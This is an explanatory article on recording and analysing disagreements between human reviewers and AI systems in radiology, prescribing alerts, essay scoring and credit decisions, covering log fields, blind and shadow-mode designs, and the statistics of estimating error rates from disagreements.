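# Recorded disagreements between human reviewers and AI systems as a tool of audit and oversight

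## What a disagreement record is and what it may mean

In many fields, a person and an AI system now assess the same case. A radiologist and an image-reading program may assess the same X-ray, or a loan officer and a scoring model the same applicant. When the two differ, the institution can act on one answer and discard the other, or it can store both, find out later which was right, and count the results over many cases. The stored disagreements are a tool for audit (checking past work for errors) and oversight (supervising a system while it is in use).

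*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old patient with ovarian cancer who had a chest X-ray to see how far the cancer had spread. The radiologist reported the image as normal. Software that compared the image with the signed report marked a spot in the upper right lung and flagged the mismatch. A CT scan confirmed a lesion there, which doctors diagnosed as a metastasis.

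The case shows one missed metastasis, but the researchers kept every mismatch from 25,104 X-rays at two Dutch hospitals. The software and the report differed on 5,289 images, about one in five. A radiologist working for the software's vendor went through all of them and found 47 in which the report had missed something that mattered to the patient's care. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of the 47, and 25 of those 35 were lung nodules. A hospital can learn from these records what its radiologists tend to miss, and that there are about 150 disagreements for every confirmed miss. Thirty-five is probably a minimum, because the vendor's radiologist spent about three seconds per image on average and the hospitals' radiologists reviewed only the 47.

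A *reviewer* is a person who judges a case that a model also judges. A *disagreement record* is a stored entry for one case in which the reviewer and the model reached different answers, along with the context needed to study it. The narrower term *override* means a reviewer's decision that departs from a model output the system had already shown them. The radiologist who missed the metastasis did not override the software, because it ran only after the report was complete.

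*Adjudication* is a later decision on who was right. It may come from a third person, a panel or a real-world outcome such as a biopsy result. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, which concerns a program for detecting bleeding in the skull, an auditing radiologist looked at the original scan before seeing the report and the AI output, and no auditor reviewed their own earlier report. The *reference answer* is the answer people treat as correct after adjudication. It can still be wrong, and it is less reliable when it comes from a three-second glance than when it comes from a biopsy.

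Comparing a model's findings with a reference answer can reveal two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a finding that the model marks but that is absent from the reference answer; a *false negative* is a real finding that the model does not mark. The counts below come from *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial of chest X-ray software in five English hospital trusts. The finding was a lung nodule, and expert review supplied the reference answer.

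| | Reference answer: nodule | Reference answer: no nodule |
|---|---|---|
| **Software marks a nodule** | True positive: 1,306 | False positive: 5,783 |
| **Software marks none** | False negative: 343 | True negative: 20,829 |

These counts cover only X-rays on which the software and the radiology report differed about at least one kind of finding, so they do not measure the software's accuracy over all 93,326 X-rays in the trial. The same terms apply to people, so the missed metastasis was a false negative by the radiologist.

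### Three arrangements that produce disagreements

In the most familiar arrangement, the model advises and a person decides. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied alerts about dangerous drug combinations in 36 primary care practices around Boston. When a doctor ordered a drug, the system used about 5,000 rules to check it against the patient's medication list. This is simpler than what most people now mean by AI, but it produces the same form of record. For a serious interaction, the doctor had to cancel the order or override the alert, and an override required a *reason code*, a fixed menu option such as "Will monitor as recommended". Over three years, doctors overrode 14,966 of 24,849 alerts. The *override rate*, which is the number of overrides divided by the number of cases in which the system showed a reviewer an output, was 60%.

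A person can also decide first and have the model check afterwards, as in the Dutch hospitals. How much work this creates depends on what triggers a flag. *Cross-Check QA* (Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood, 2023) describes a much narrower trigger for urgent CT scans. A scan was flagged only if the radiologist's report was negative, the AI result was positive, and nobody had opened the AI result. More than 111,000 scans produced 46 flags, of which 26 were real misses.

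A German breast-screening study combined after-the-fact checking with advice. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe a "safety net" alert, which appeared after a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious if the software had rated it highly suspicious. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the alert. Among 260,739 women, it appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The other 1,156 were overrides, in which radiologists kept the judgment they had formed before seeing the alert.

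In the remaining arrangement, the person and the machine judge separately and someone compares their answers. The essay section of the GMAT, the admission test for business schools, worked this way from 1999. One person and a program called e-rater each scored every essay, and according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *E-rater essay scorer gets test run with GMAT* (1999), a third reader stepped in if the scores differed by more than one point. A *blind judgement* is a score that the person gives before seeing the machine's, or without ever seeing it, so the machine cannot have influenced it. If the reviewer sees the machine's advice before forming a view, nobody can tell from the record what the reviewer would have decided alone.

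The GMAT rule also shows that someone has to decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement. *An Evaluation of IntelliMetric Essay Scoring System* (Rudner, Garcia and Welch, 2005) compared pairs of human readers on six essay questions. The two readers gave identical scores on 54% to 62% of essays and came within one point of each other on 94% to 98%. With a one-point difference allowed, about 4% of essays went to a third reader, whereas some 40% would have gone if any difference had counted.

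### Possible explanations of a single disagreement

The most obvious explanation for a disagreement is that the model is wrong, and sometimes this explains nearly all of them. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared a commercial nodule detector with radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans and found at least one difference in 546. In one patient, the tool reported an 8 mm nodule in the middle lobe of the right lung, while the radiologist had described a 9 mm nodule in the upper lobe. An experienced chest radiologist adjudicated the differences and sided with the original report in all but two scans, though seeing that report may have biased the adjudicator towards it. The German screening study has stronger evidence from fewer cases. In 20 cases, the software tagged the examination as normal, but radiologists sent the woman for further evaluation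 and she turned out to have cancer.

The reviewer may also be at fault. Slight and colleagues took the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and drew eight overrides from each. Using criteria from a physician and a pharmacist, they classed 158 of the 496 overrides as inappropriate. Some of these let a patient take sildenafil, a drug for erectile dysfunction, with tamsulosin, a prostate drug, though the combination can sharply lower blood pressure. Even among these prescribers, 68% of the overrides were appropriate.

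When a reviewer and a model disagree, both can be wrong, but only if the question allows more than two answers. One of them must match the reference answer on a yes-or-no question, but both can miss it when judging a score, size or location. For example, a human reader might give an essay a 2 and the program a 4, and a third reader might then settle on 3. If the first reader and the program had both given it a 4, they would have made a *shared error*, meaning that they agreed on the same wrong answer, and there would have been no disagreement to record.

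Other disagreements arise because one side had information that the other lacked. A few doctors in the Boston study explained that the patient had stopped taking one of the two drugs. The alert was correct for the medication list in the computer, but the list was out of date. In the Dutch study, the vendor's radiologist checked for misses without access to earlier scans. The hospitals rejected three of the 47 supposed misses because the finding was already known and had not changed. Nobody in these examples reasoned badly, so the remedy is a current medication list or access to the old scans, rather than retraining the doctor or adjusting the model's threshold.

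Sometimes the rule itself is unclear, and two careful judges can read it differently. Hate speech is a standard example, since labellers often disagree about what counts as hateful. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) cites an argument by Aroyo and Welty that disagreement among labellers often reflects real ambiguity in the task. One way to look for such ambiguity is to measure how often experts disagree with each other. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents respond to false accusations of error, experts audited 60 agent runs. On the two main behavioural measures, they gave identical labels in 90% and 92% of cases, and the automated judge matched them in 85% and 88%. The gap is hard to interpret with so few runs, but the judge disagreed with the experts only slightly more often than they disagreed with each other, so some of its apparent errors may come from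 an unclear scoring rule.

The reviewer may also have acted in bad faith. Suppose a loan officer waives the minimum credit score for white applicants and enforces it for Black applicants. Each decision could have an innocent explanation on its own, so a pattern may only show up across applicants. *Credit Scoring Models*, a 1997 bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, described how examiners could compare applicants approved by override with rejected members of a legally protected group who had similar scores, and ask whether the rejected applicants were as well qualified. An unexplained difference in outcomes is evidence of unequal treatment, although it does not establish what any one officer intended.

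Finally, the record may be faulty. The Dutch software had no information about what the radiologists had seen except what it could extract from their reports. In a sample of 529 flagged reports, Topff and colleagues found that 94 contained loose phrases such as "known extensive disease". A radiologist who wrote that may have seen the same thing the software detected, in which case the recorded disagreement came from the wording. Reason codes can also mislead. In Boston, doctors had promised to monitor the patient in 121 of the appropriate overrides, but the charts showed that they did so in only 43.

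More than one of these explanations can apply to the same case. For example, a vague rule makes honest mistakes more likely and also gives a dishonest reviewer an excuse. An auditor who knows only that two answers differ cannot tell which explanations apply.

### Where the practice comes from

Hospitals, testing companies and banks each began recording disagreements independently. Hospitals were worried that doctors were ignoring drug-safety alerts. Early research by Weingart and colleagues found that physicians overrode about 90% of drug-allergy and serious drug-interaction alerts when the threshold for a warning was too low. Some 20 years later, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that 92% of 7,098 alerts at one hospital were overridden. In essay scoring, two people originally scored each GMAT essay and a third resolved large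 gaps. The procedure stayed the same when a program replaced one of the two readers, and Rudner and colleagues describe the machine's score as "a check on the human rater". Banks were concerned that staff would undermine their credit-scoring models by overriding them. A 1997 bulletin, since rescinded by the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), asked banks to track overrides by reason and to measure how the resulting loans performed.

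Disagreement records have had three uses. The first is finding faults in the model. The FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, wrote in its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* that a model often needed revision if its override rate was high or if overrides consistently improved on its results. The second is checking reviewers. In the Boston sample, 37 of the 62 prescribers had at least three inappropriate overrides among their eight, a pattern that no single chart would reveal. The third is detecting *drift*, a change over time in how a model, its reviewers or the incoming cases behave. ETS, the testing organisation that built e-rater, acknowledges that human essay scorers are prone to drift. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* gives an example for models. Researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 British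 screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care, and found that the distribution of the data had shifted enough that the system's decision threshold needed recalibration.

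## How disagreements are captured and what the record must hold

A disagreement record needs both the AI's answer and the reviewer's, but ordinary software often keeps only one. If a support worker edits an AI-drafted reply before sending it, the company may save the final text and lose the draft and the reason for the change. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for storing the edit together with the reviewer's reason.

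### From case to entry

When a case arrives, the system gives it an identifier. The system stores the model's output with the time and the model's version, then stores the reviewer's judgement separately instead of overwriting the output. Software then compares the two answers under a rule chosen in advance, such as the GMAT's one-point allowance, and records the result.

The record needs a unit for comparing the reviewer's judgment with the AI's. IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), a trial standard for exchanging data between medical systems, uses the smallest result that someone can assess. That might be a lung nodule or only the nodule's diameter, so a radiologist can accept the nodule and correct the measurement. If the imaging software delivers its findings as a PDF, the radiologist can only accept or reject the whole document, and the record doesn't show whether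 a rejected PDF had one wrong finding or five.

The record must also keep the AI's original output, because an auditor who had only the corrected version would not learn what the reviewer had rejected. Under the IHE standard, when a radiologist rejects some of the AI's findings, the system creates a new version that contains only the confirmed ones. It hides the old version from other doctors, who might otherwise act on a rejected finding, but quality staff can still retrieve it.

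Two technical rules make the entries more trustworthy. Shahid and colleagues require the system to save a decision and its log entry in a single operation, so that neither can exist without the other. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) adds a hash to each entry, a short code computed from the entry's contents. Each entry also contains the previous entry's hash, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. A biopsy result that arrives months later therefore goes into a new entry linked to the original.

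### The fields, with an example

In the invented entry below, a radiologist reads a chest X-ray and records an answer before seeing the output of a program that looks for nodules.

| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Case | To find the image and patient file again without copying them into the log | X-ray 48213 |
| Model and version | To keep one version's errors apart from the next version's | Nodule detector 3.2 |
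| Output and confidence | To preserve what the model produced and how strongly it favoured that answer | Nodule, right upper lobe; 0.81 |
| First judgement | To show what the reviewer concluded alone | No nodule, 09:14:05 |
| Output shown, and when | To tell an override from a disagreement the reviewer never knew about | Yes, 09:14:10 |
| Final judgement | To show whether the reviewer's answer changed | No nodule, 09:14:52 |
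| Reason | To help explain the difference | Code: "Known finding". Comment: "Old scar, same as 2023" |
| Time spent | To show whether the reviewer had time to look | 75 seconds before seeing the output, 42 after |
| Reviewer | To find patterns across one person's cases | R-017 |
| Later outcome | To establish who was right | Added three weeks later: CT shows a 9 mm nodule at that spot |

The radiologist missed the nodule, looked again when the software marked it, and dismissed it for a reason that turned out to be wrong. If the hospital had stored only the final report, the case would look like a simple miss.

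Solozobov's schema covers most of these fields. Whenever someone overrides a model, the entry must include the original output, the replacement, the time, the person (under a pseudonym) and the reason. The schema also has a field for how long the person took to respond. But it has no dedicated field for a judgement formed before the output appeared, so an organisation that adopted it unchanged could count overrides but might not learn how often the model had changed someone's mind.

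Besides a yes or no, the final judgement can record whether an edit kept the intent of the original, as Shahid and colleagues do with a marker. A reviewer who rewords a refund letter but still grants the refund agrees with the decision and dislikes the wording, while one who refuses the refund disagrees with the decision, which calls for a different repair to the model.

Some records also store the steps of the argument. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) gives a demonstration record for a machine fault, in which the system scored a faulty sensor (0.91) slightly above a faulty linkage (0.84) as the cause. The reviewer rejected one piece of evidence because it did not apply to that serial number, and added a note that replacing the sensor had not helped. The sensor's score fell to −1.02, and the reviewer approved the linkage as the cause. An auditor can see which evidence the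 reviewer and the system disagreed about, though few reviewers with a long queue could work in this much detail.

### Blind, AI-first and silent designs

The times in the example matter because a model's output changes the judgement that follows it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined a trial in 15 US primary care clinics. The software recommended drugs and tests for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It displayed an alert with these recommendations to a randomly chosen group of doctors and ran without showing anything to the rest. Doctors who could see the alert placed orders in line with its recommendations 49.9% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the others.

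The alert therefore removed about 15 potential disagreements in every 100. Persuasion was probably not the only cause, since the alert also came with orders already ticked and would not close until the doctor responded. The effect was not harmful, because blood pressure fell more among the patients whose doctors saw the alert. But a wrong output influences reviewers in the same way. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, and when it leads a reviewer to adopt a wrong answer, the result is a shared error.

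In an AI-first design, the reviewer sees the model's output before giving any judgement. This takes the least work, because the reviewer reads each case once and has the model's help from the start. However, it produces weaker evidence, because the override rate understates how often the reviewer would have disagreed with the model after judging the case alone.

In a blind design, the reviewer records a judgement that cannot be changed, and only then sees the AI's output. This gives the fullest record, because an auditor can see both the unaided answer and any later change. It also adds a step to every case and prevents the model from saving time on the first reading. Reviewers who know that software will check their answers may take less care over them. An organisation could limit these drawbacks by requiring a blind first judgement on only a random sample of cases. The Dutch hospitals got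 blind judgements without extra work for the reporting radiologists, but someone then had to sort through thousands of mismatches.

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the system stores the model's output and shows it to nobody involved in the decision. Google's mammography system ran this way at the British screening sites. Shahid and colleagues recommend silent running as the first stage for a new AI agent. In the next stage people review every output, and after that the organisation decides by policy which outputs need review. Silent running keeps every judgement blind without adding a step for the reviewer.

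The main drawback of silent running is that the people whose cases the model judges may not benefit from what it finds. If the model finds a tumour that the radiologist missed, the patient gains nothing unless someone checks the stored outputs in time. In the kidney trial, patients in the silent group went without an alert that turned out to help. The record also lacks reasons for the disagreements, since the reviewers did not know that they were disagreeing with anything, so somebody has to investigate each one afterwards. Because reviewers don't see the outputs, silent running produces no overrides and cannot show how they will treat the model once it goes live.

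### Reading the reviewer's answer out of a report

These designs are simplest when the reviewer enters an answer in a form. But radiologists write reports in prose, and they often resist requests to verify AI results as they work, according to *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025). Software can instead read the finished report, turn it into a label such as "bleeding" or "no bleeding", and compare that label with the model's output.

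Flanders and colleagues studied 29,766 head CT scans from 14 hospitals. A commercial detector for bleeding inside the skull had marked 1,469 of the scans. Nine language models then classified the summary section of each radiologist's report by whether it described acute bleeding. The radiologists gave no direct feedback on the detector, but they could see its results while dictating. This was therefore an AI-first design, and their reports were not independent of the detector's output.

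Two of the researchers read 1,726 of the reports, including all those where the detector and the language models' combined answer differed. They judged 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to label. For example, a report might note only that nothing had changed since the last scan. A doctor with the earlier report would understand this, but a program can't use it without that report.

The language models also misread some clear reports, often taking a scalp swelling or a pool of blood under the scalp for bleeding inside the skull. Suppose the detector correctly marks nothing and the radiologist correctly describes a scalp injury. If a language model reads the report as "bleeding", the system records a false disagreement in which the radiologist found a bleed and the detector missed it. The same misreading can also remove a real disagreement from the log if the detector marks a bleed that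 is not there.

Bleeding is rare, so even a small error rate can produce more false disagreements than real ones. The detector left 28,297 scans unmarked. If a language model wrongly read bleeding into 1% of their reports, it would create about 283 false disagreements. When the best single model was tested on the 1,490 reports that the researchers could label with confidence, 22% of the reports it labelled as bleeding described none. Most of those 1,490 reports came from disputed cases, which are harder than usual. Newer language models would probably do better, but they would not make a vague report clearer.

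The detector's apparent quality also depended on which language models read the reports. Flanders and colleagues scored the detector's agreement with the reports on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The same detector, run on the same scans, scored 0.57 when all nine language models voted on what the reports meant and 0.52 when GPT-4o alone decided.

Careful preparation can help. Flanders and colleagues cite a study in which Rohren and colleagues developed their GPT-4o instructions on real reports before using them. In 200 scans that a bleed detector had marked, they found one misread report and no ambiguous ones. The American College of Radiology (ACR) uses language models in the same way for Assess-AI, a registry that compares AI results with radiology reports from many hospitals.

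An entry made this way needs a field that records how the system obtained the reviewer's answer. The IHE standard has separate codes for an automated comparison with one person's report, a direct assessment by one person, and an assessment by several people. Without such a code, an auditor could mistake a language model's reading of a report for a radiologist's direct assessment of the output.

### What reviewers give as reasons

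The reason field is often the least informative part of the record. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two Saudi hospitals where doctors overrode 4,231,743 drug alerts, or 95.2% of the total, in two and a half years. The system asked for a reason each time, but about four in five entries did not give one. "No Overridden Reason Selected" accounted for 37.7% of the overrides, and another 43.4% had "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that a doctor overrode the alert.

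Doctors could also type a comment, but did so for only 13,461 overrides, about 0.3%. Of these, 68% were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". A few were informative. One explained that the patient was struggling with refills that came due at different times, so the doctor had issued all the prescriptions together.

Almost 80% of the alerts warned of duplicate medicines, and a doctor who made up a 9 mg dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several. Two pharmacists checked 307 overrides against the patients' records and judged 244 appropriate, so most of the doctors in that sample seem to have had a good reason and not bothered to give it.

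The kidney-disease alert appeared far less often, 1,243 times in a year, and doctors gave more meaningful reasons for overriding it. They overrode it 742 times, or 59.6%. They chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" 283 times, "will review chart" 188 times, "will discuss with patient" 179 times and "other" 81 times. In the remaining 11 cases, they planned to order a different dose.

These answers make sense, but they depended on which options the menu offered. In 650 of the 742 overrides, the doctor promised to do something later. No option let a doctor object that the recommendation was wrong for the patient, and those objections appeared in the 98 comments instead. One doctor wrote "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the patient had previously had a dangerous swelling reaction to the recommended type of drug. Other comments included "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease),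 "Not PCP" (the doctor was not the patient's primary care physician) and "x", which gave no reason.

Doctors could also postpone the alert until the next visit, and did so 182 times. Postponing required no explanation, and some doctors may have done it to avoid giving one. Accepting the alert required no explanation either, which makes agreeing a little easier than disagreeing.

Menu choices are easy to count, but they only capture reasons the designer thought of. Free text requires much more reading and can reveal problems nobody expected. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes two US health systems that collected 623,270 override comments in about three years. Many were notes about the patient rather than complaints about the alert. Staff used an algorithm to pick out those that expressed irritation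 and read a compilation every working day. One comment, that a patient had "already received beta blocker", led them to discover that an alert's list of beta blockers omitted carvedilol. After they added it, the alert appeared 97% less often.

The same health systems put smiling, neutral and frowning faces on each alert, and these opened a separate feedback form. The form brought in only 2,639 comments, but Rubins and colleagues found that a larger share of them pointed to something worth fixing, because users knew they were giving feedback on the alert. A sensible record would combine the two approaches by offering a short menu that includes "wrong for this patient", "information out of date" and "not my patient", along with an optional comment. Neither will help much if the alert appears so often that people stop reading it.

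Even a sincere click may not show the reviewer's final judgement. In the kidney trial, doctors who accepted a recommended order still had to sign it, and they signed only about a third. Some who overrode the alert commented "done" or "already discussed", which suggests that they agreed with it. Others who overrode it later ordered a recommended drug from a different screen. The record should therefore base the final judgement on what the reviewer did in the end, such as signing the prescription, and not only on the button they pressed.

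### Logging the cases in which both agree

We can calculate the kidney trial's override rate, 742 overrides or 59.6%, only because the software logged all 1,243 times the alert appeared. A log of disagreements alone would not have included that total. Without the total, forty overrides in a month could mean that reviewers reject half of the model's outputs or almost none of them.

A record of agreement needs nearly all the fields in the example entry, including the model version, the output, whether the reviewer saw it, the reviewer's identifier and the time spent, but it does not need a reason. Solozobov's schema requires every entry to state whether an override occurred, so it records agreements too. To save space, it allows a lightweight entry for routine decisions, which can omit the model's identifier. Without that identifier, an organisation that used lightweight entries for agreements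 could calculate an overall override rate but could not compare models.

A log that counts unreviewed cases as agreements understates how often reviewers override the model. Shahid and colleagues give an example policy in which outputs with a confidence of 0.85 or more go out with no review or only an occasional check, unless the work is high-risk. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases under such a policy, and people review 400 of them and override 40. The override rate is 10% of reviewed cases, but it appears to be 4% if the log counts the 600 unreviewed cases as agreements.

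The IHE standard has separate labels for AI results that the reviewer accepted, results that nobody assessed, and results that the reviewer examined but could not decide on. It also warns that records from ordinary reporting are of limited use for performance statistics. A radiologist reports the findings that matter for the patient and may leave out a correct but trivial one. To measure performance, someone has to give every finding a status, including those the model missed.

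The log should also include cases where one of the answers is missing. Flanders and colleagues had no count of the scans that the detector had failed to process. The *Assess AI Report User Guide* describes an ACR registry report that lists the reverse case, AI results submitted without a matching radiology report. If a detector tends to fail on blurred or unusual scans and the log omits those scans, its agreement rate will cover only the easier part of the hospital's work.

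## What disagreement rates can and cannot prove

A hospital that logs every case can calculate how often its reviewers and its model disagree, but it may not know how often either is wrong. How much it can infer about their error rates depends on which cases someone has checked against a reference answer.

### The arithmetic for a yes-or-no question

Take a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer in every case. Let *m* be the share of cases in which only the model is wrong, *h* the share in which only the human reviewer is wrong, and *s* the share in which both are wrong.

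| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | Agreement: 1 − *m* − *h* − *s* | Disagreement: *h* |
| **Model wrong** | Disagreement: *m* | Agreement: *s* |

The reviewer and the model differ only when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is *d* = *m* + *h*, where *m* is the share of cases in which only the model is wrong and *h* is the share in which only the reviewer is wrong. If both are wrong in a share *s* of cases, the model's error rate is *m* + *s* and the reviewer's is *h* + *s*, which add up to *d* + 2*s*. The two error rates therefore total at least *d*, and at least one of them must be *d*/2 or more. If a reviewer and a model differ on 20% of cases, one of them is wrong on at least 10%, but the disagreement rate alone does not show which.

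A low disagreement rate does not guarantee that the reviewer or the model is accurate. The rate would be zero if both were always right, but also if both always gave the same wrong answer.

Adjudicating the disagreements separates *m* from *h*. The difference between the two error rates is (*m* + *s*) − (*h* + *s*), which equals *m* − *h*. The hospital can therefore tell which of the two errs more and by how many percentage points, but not how often either errs or the ratio between their error rates, because those figures depend on *s*.

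The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on reporting medical test results gives an example in which a new test and an older, imperfect one disagree on nine of 220 patients. A reliable third test agrees with the new test on eight of the nine. The two tests also give the same wrong answer for seven other patients, so the new test makes 8 errors in total and the old one makes 15. Assuming that the tests are right whenever they agree would reduce those totals to 1 and 8. The difference would still be seven errors, but the new test would appear to make one-eighth as many errors as the old one, when it actually makes about half as many.

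Some investigators go further and change the old test's result wherever the third test contradicts it, then recalculate the agreement. In this example, that raises agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The FDA advises against it because the procedure can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. Even a coin flip in place of the third test would raise the figure. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a more careful approach. A third method matched the new system in 55 of 86 conflicting results and the comparison test in 31, but the study left all the original results unchanged and did not treat the retest as proof of which test was right.

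Knowing which judge makes more errors may not settle which is better, because a missed tumour and a false alarm rarely matter equally. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the F1 score, which rewards a classifier for finding real positives and penalises both misses and false alarms. In its example, two classifiers judge ten items, four of which are really positive. They agree that three items are positive and four are negative, and they disagree on the other three. The first classifier calls those three positive and the second calls them negative. Only one is positive, so the second classifier is more accurate by one item. Which one has the higher F1 score still depends on how many of the three items they both called positive really are.

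The F1 ranking depends on where the remaining three positives are. If they are among the agreed negatives, the first classifier scores 0.20 and the second scores 0. If they are the agreed positives, the scores are 0.80 and 0.86. To settle the ranking, someone has to label some of the agreed items, though a few are often enough. In tests on 3,200 pairs of classifiers, each judging 500 items, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues needed about 55 labels on average for the disagreements and 20 more for selected agreements to guarantee a choice within 0.01 of the better F1 score.

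### A worked example

Suppose a hospital's reviewers and its model judge the same 10,000 cases and disagree on 400. The disagreement rate is 4%, so either the model or the reviewers, or both, must have an error rate of at least 2%. Adjudicators find that the model was wrong in 240 of the disagreements and the reviewers in 160. The model's error rate is therefore at least 2.4%, and the reviewers' is at least 1.6%.

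The hospital then draws 500 of the 9,600 agreements at random and compares them with reference answers. Both sides were wrong in five, or 1% of the sample, which suggests about 96 shared errors among all the agreements.

| | Errors found in disagreements | Estimated shared errors | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | 240 | 96 | 336 | 3.36% |
| **Reviewers** | 160 | 96 | 256 | 2.56% |

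The two rates still differ by 0.8 percentage points, as the adjudication had already shown, but both are almost a point higher than they looked.

The hospital could have calculated the number of shared errors without a check only if the errors were independent, meaning that reviewers err as often on cases the model gets wrong as on cases it gets right. In the example, reviewers were wrong in 1.6% of the cases the model got right (160 of roughly 9,750) and 29% of the cases it got wrong. Applying the 1.6% rate to the model's errors would predict about 4 shared errors instead of 96.

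Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this overlap when two models judge false statements. It applies equally to a person and a model. If their error rates are *p* and *q*, then

*s* = *pq* + *ρ*√[*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)]

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. When the errors are independent, *ρ* is 0 and only *pq* remains; in the hospital example it is about 0.31. The shared error rate can never exceed the lower of the two error rates. For judges who err 10% and 5% of the time, it would be 0.5% with independent errors and 5% if the better judge's errors were all shared. Even an auditor who knew both error rates could therefore be out by a factor of ten.

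Reviewers and AI systems can make the same errors. A faint nodule is hard for both a radiologist and a program to see, and an out-of-date medication list misleads anyone who relies on it. Automation bias adds more shared errors. Suppose the hospital's reviewers had seen the model's answers first and accepted 100 more of its 240 wrong answers. Disagreements would fall from 400 to 300, which looks like progress, but the reviewers' errors would rise from 256 to 356.

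*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) found that shared inputs caused every miss that four language models had in common in a sample of company filings. The models searched 15,600 US annual reports for numerical thresholds in debt covenants, the conditions that a borrower promises to meet. All four read the same selected passages under the same instructions. Two other models then read whole filings from a sample and found a threshold in 16 of 220 that all four had marked as having none.

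The keyword rules had left out the relevant passage in five of the 16, so none of the four models had seen it. The instructions had not asked for that kind of clause in another eight. Software rules had discarded the other three, including one that all four models had correctly extracted from a sentence broken across two pages. A fifth model given the same passages, instructions and rules would probably have missed most of them too. Gun estimated that about 5% of the unanimous negatives were wrong, or about 1% under a narrower definition of a threshold.

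### How many agreements to check

*Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits Meier with proposing in 1998 that laboratories retest all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. The FDA considers this retesting necessary for an unbiased estimate of a test's accuracy. However, the sample has to be large because shared errors are usually rare.

The estimate of 96 shared errors is imprecise because it rests on only five errors found in 500 checks. The exact 95% confidence interval, a range of rates reasonably compatible with the sample, runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Among 9,600 agreements, that is about 30 to 220 shared errors. The model's error rate could be between 2.7% and 4.6%, and the reviewers' between 1.9% and 3.8%. Even if the check had found no shared errors, there could still have been about 70.

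If the true rate is 1%, the hospital would need about 1,300 checks to estimate it to within half a percentage point, and about 3,700 to estimate it to within a quarter of a point. That is more than nine times as many cases as it originally had to adjudicate. A smaller sample can still rule out a disastrously high rate, which may be enough for many purposes.

An auditor can use the checks more efficiently by dividing the agreements into groups. Gun found thresholds in 11 of 60 unanimous negatives with a debt contract attached, in 5 of 120 without one, and in none of 40 where the keyword rules had selected no text. Sampling the first group heavily makes sense if the auditor draws cases at random within each group and weights the results by group size. Picking only suspicious cases finds more errors but does not give their overall rate. The checker must also be able to notice the error. A checker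 who relies on the same bad medication list as the reviewer and the model will miss it too.

An organisation that repeats these checks also needs to tell real deterioration from chance. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose a formal statistical test for this. The organisation decides in advance how large a fall in performance it will tolerate and how often it will accept a false alarm, then compares reference-checked cases from before and after deployment. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

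Suppose a second check at the hospital finds nine shared errors in 500, up from five. Chance could easily produce that increase. The hospital would need about 2,300 checks in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Control charts, which plot results as they arrive, can spread this work over time. But Dolin and colleagues stress that any direct test of performance needs reference answers, which are often late, expensive or unavailable.

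### When there are more than two answers

On a question with several possible answers, let *b* be the share of cases in which the reviewer and the model give different wrong answers, and let *s* remain the share in which they give the same wrong answer. The disagreement rate *d* becomes *m* + *h* + *b*, and the two error rates sum to *d* + *b* + 2*s*. At least one of them is still *d*/2 or more, and the difference between them is still *m* − *h*. The main change is that adjudication now uncovers some of the joint errors, those counted in *b*.

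Agreement between people and models is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be if they chose their wrong answers at random. With four equally attractive wrong options, two independent judges who were both wrong would agree only a quarter of the time. In practice, nearly everyone chooses the same wrong answer on some questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

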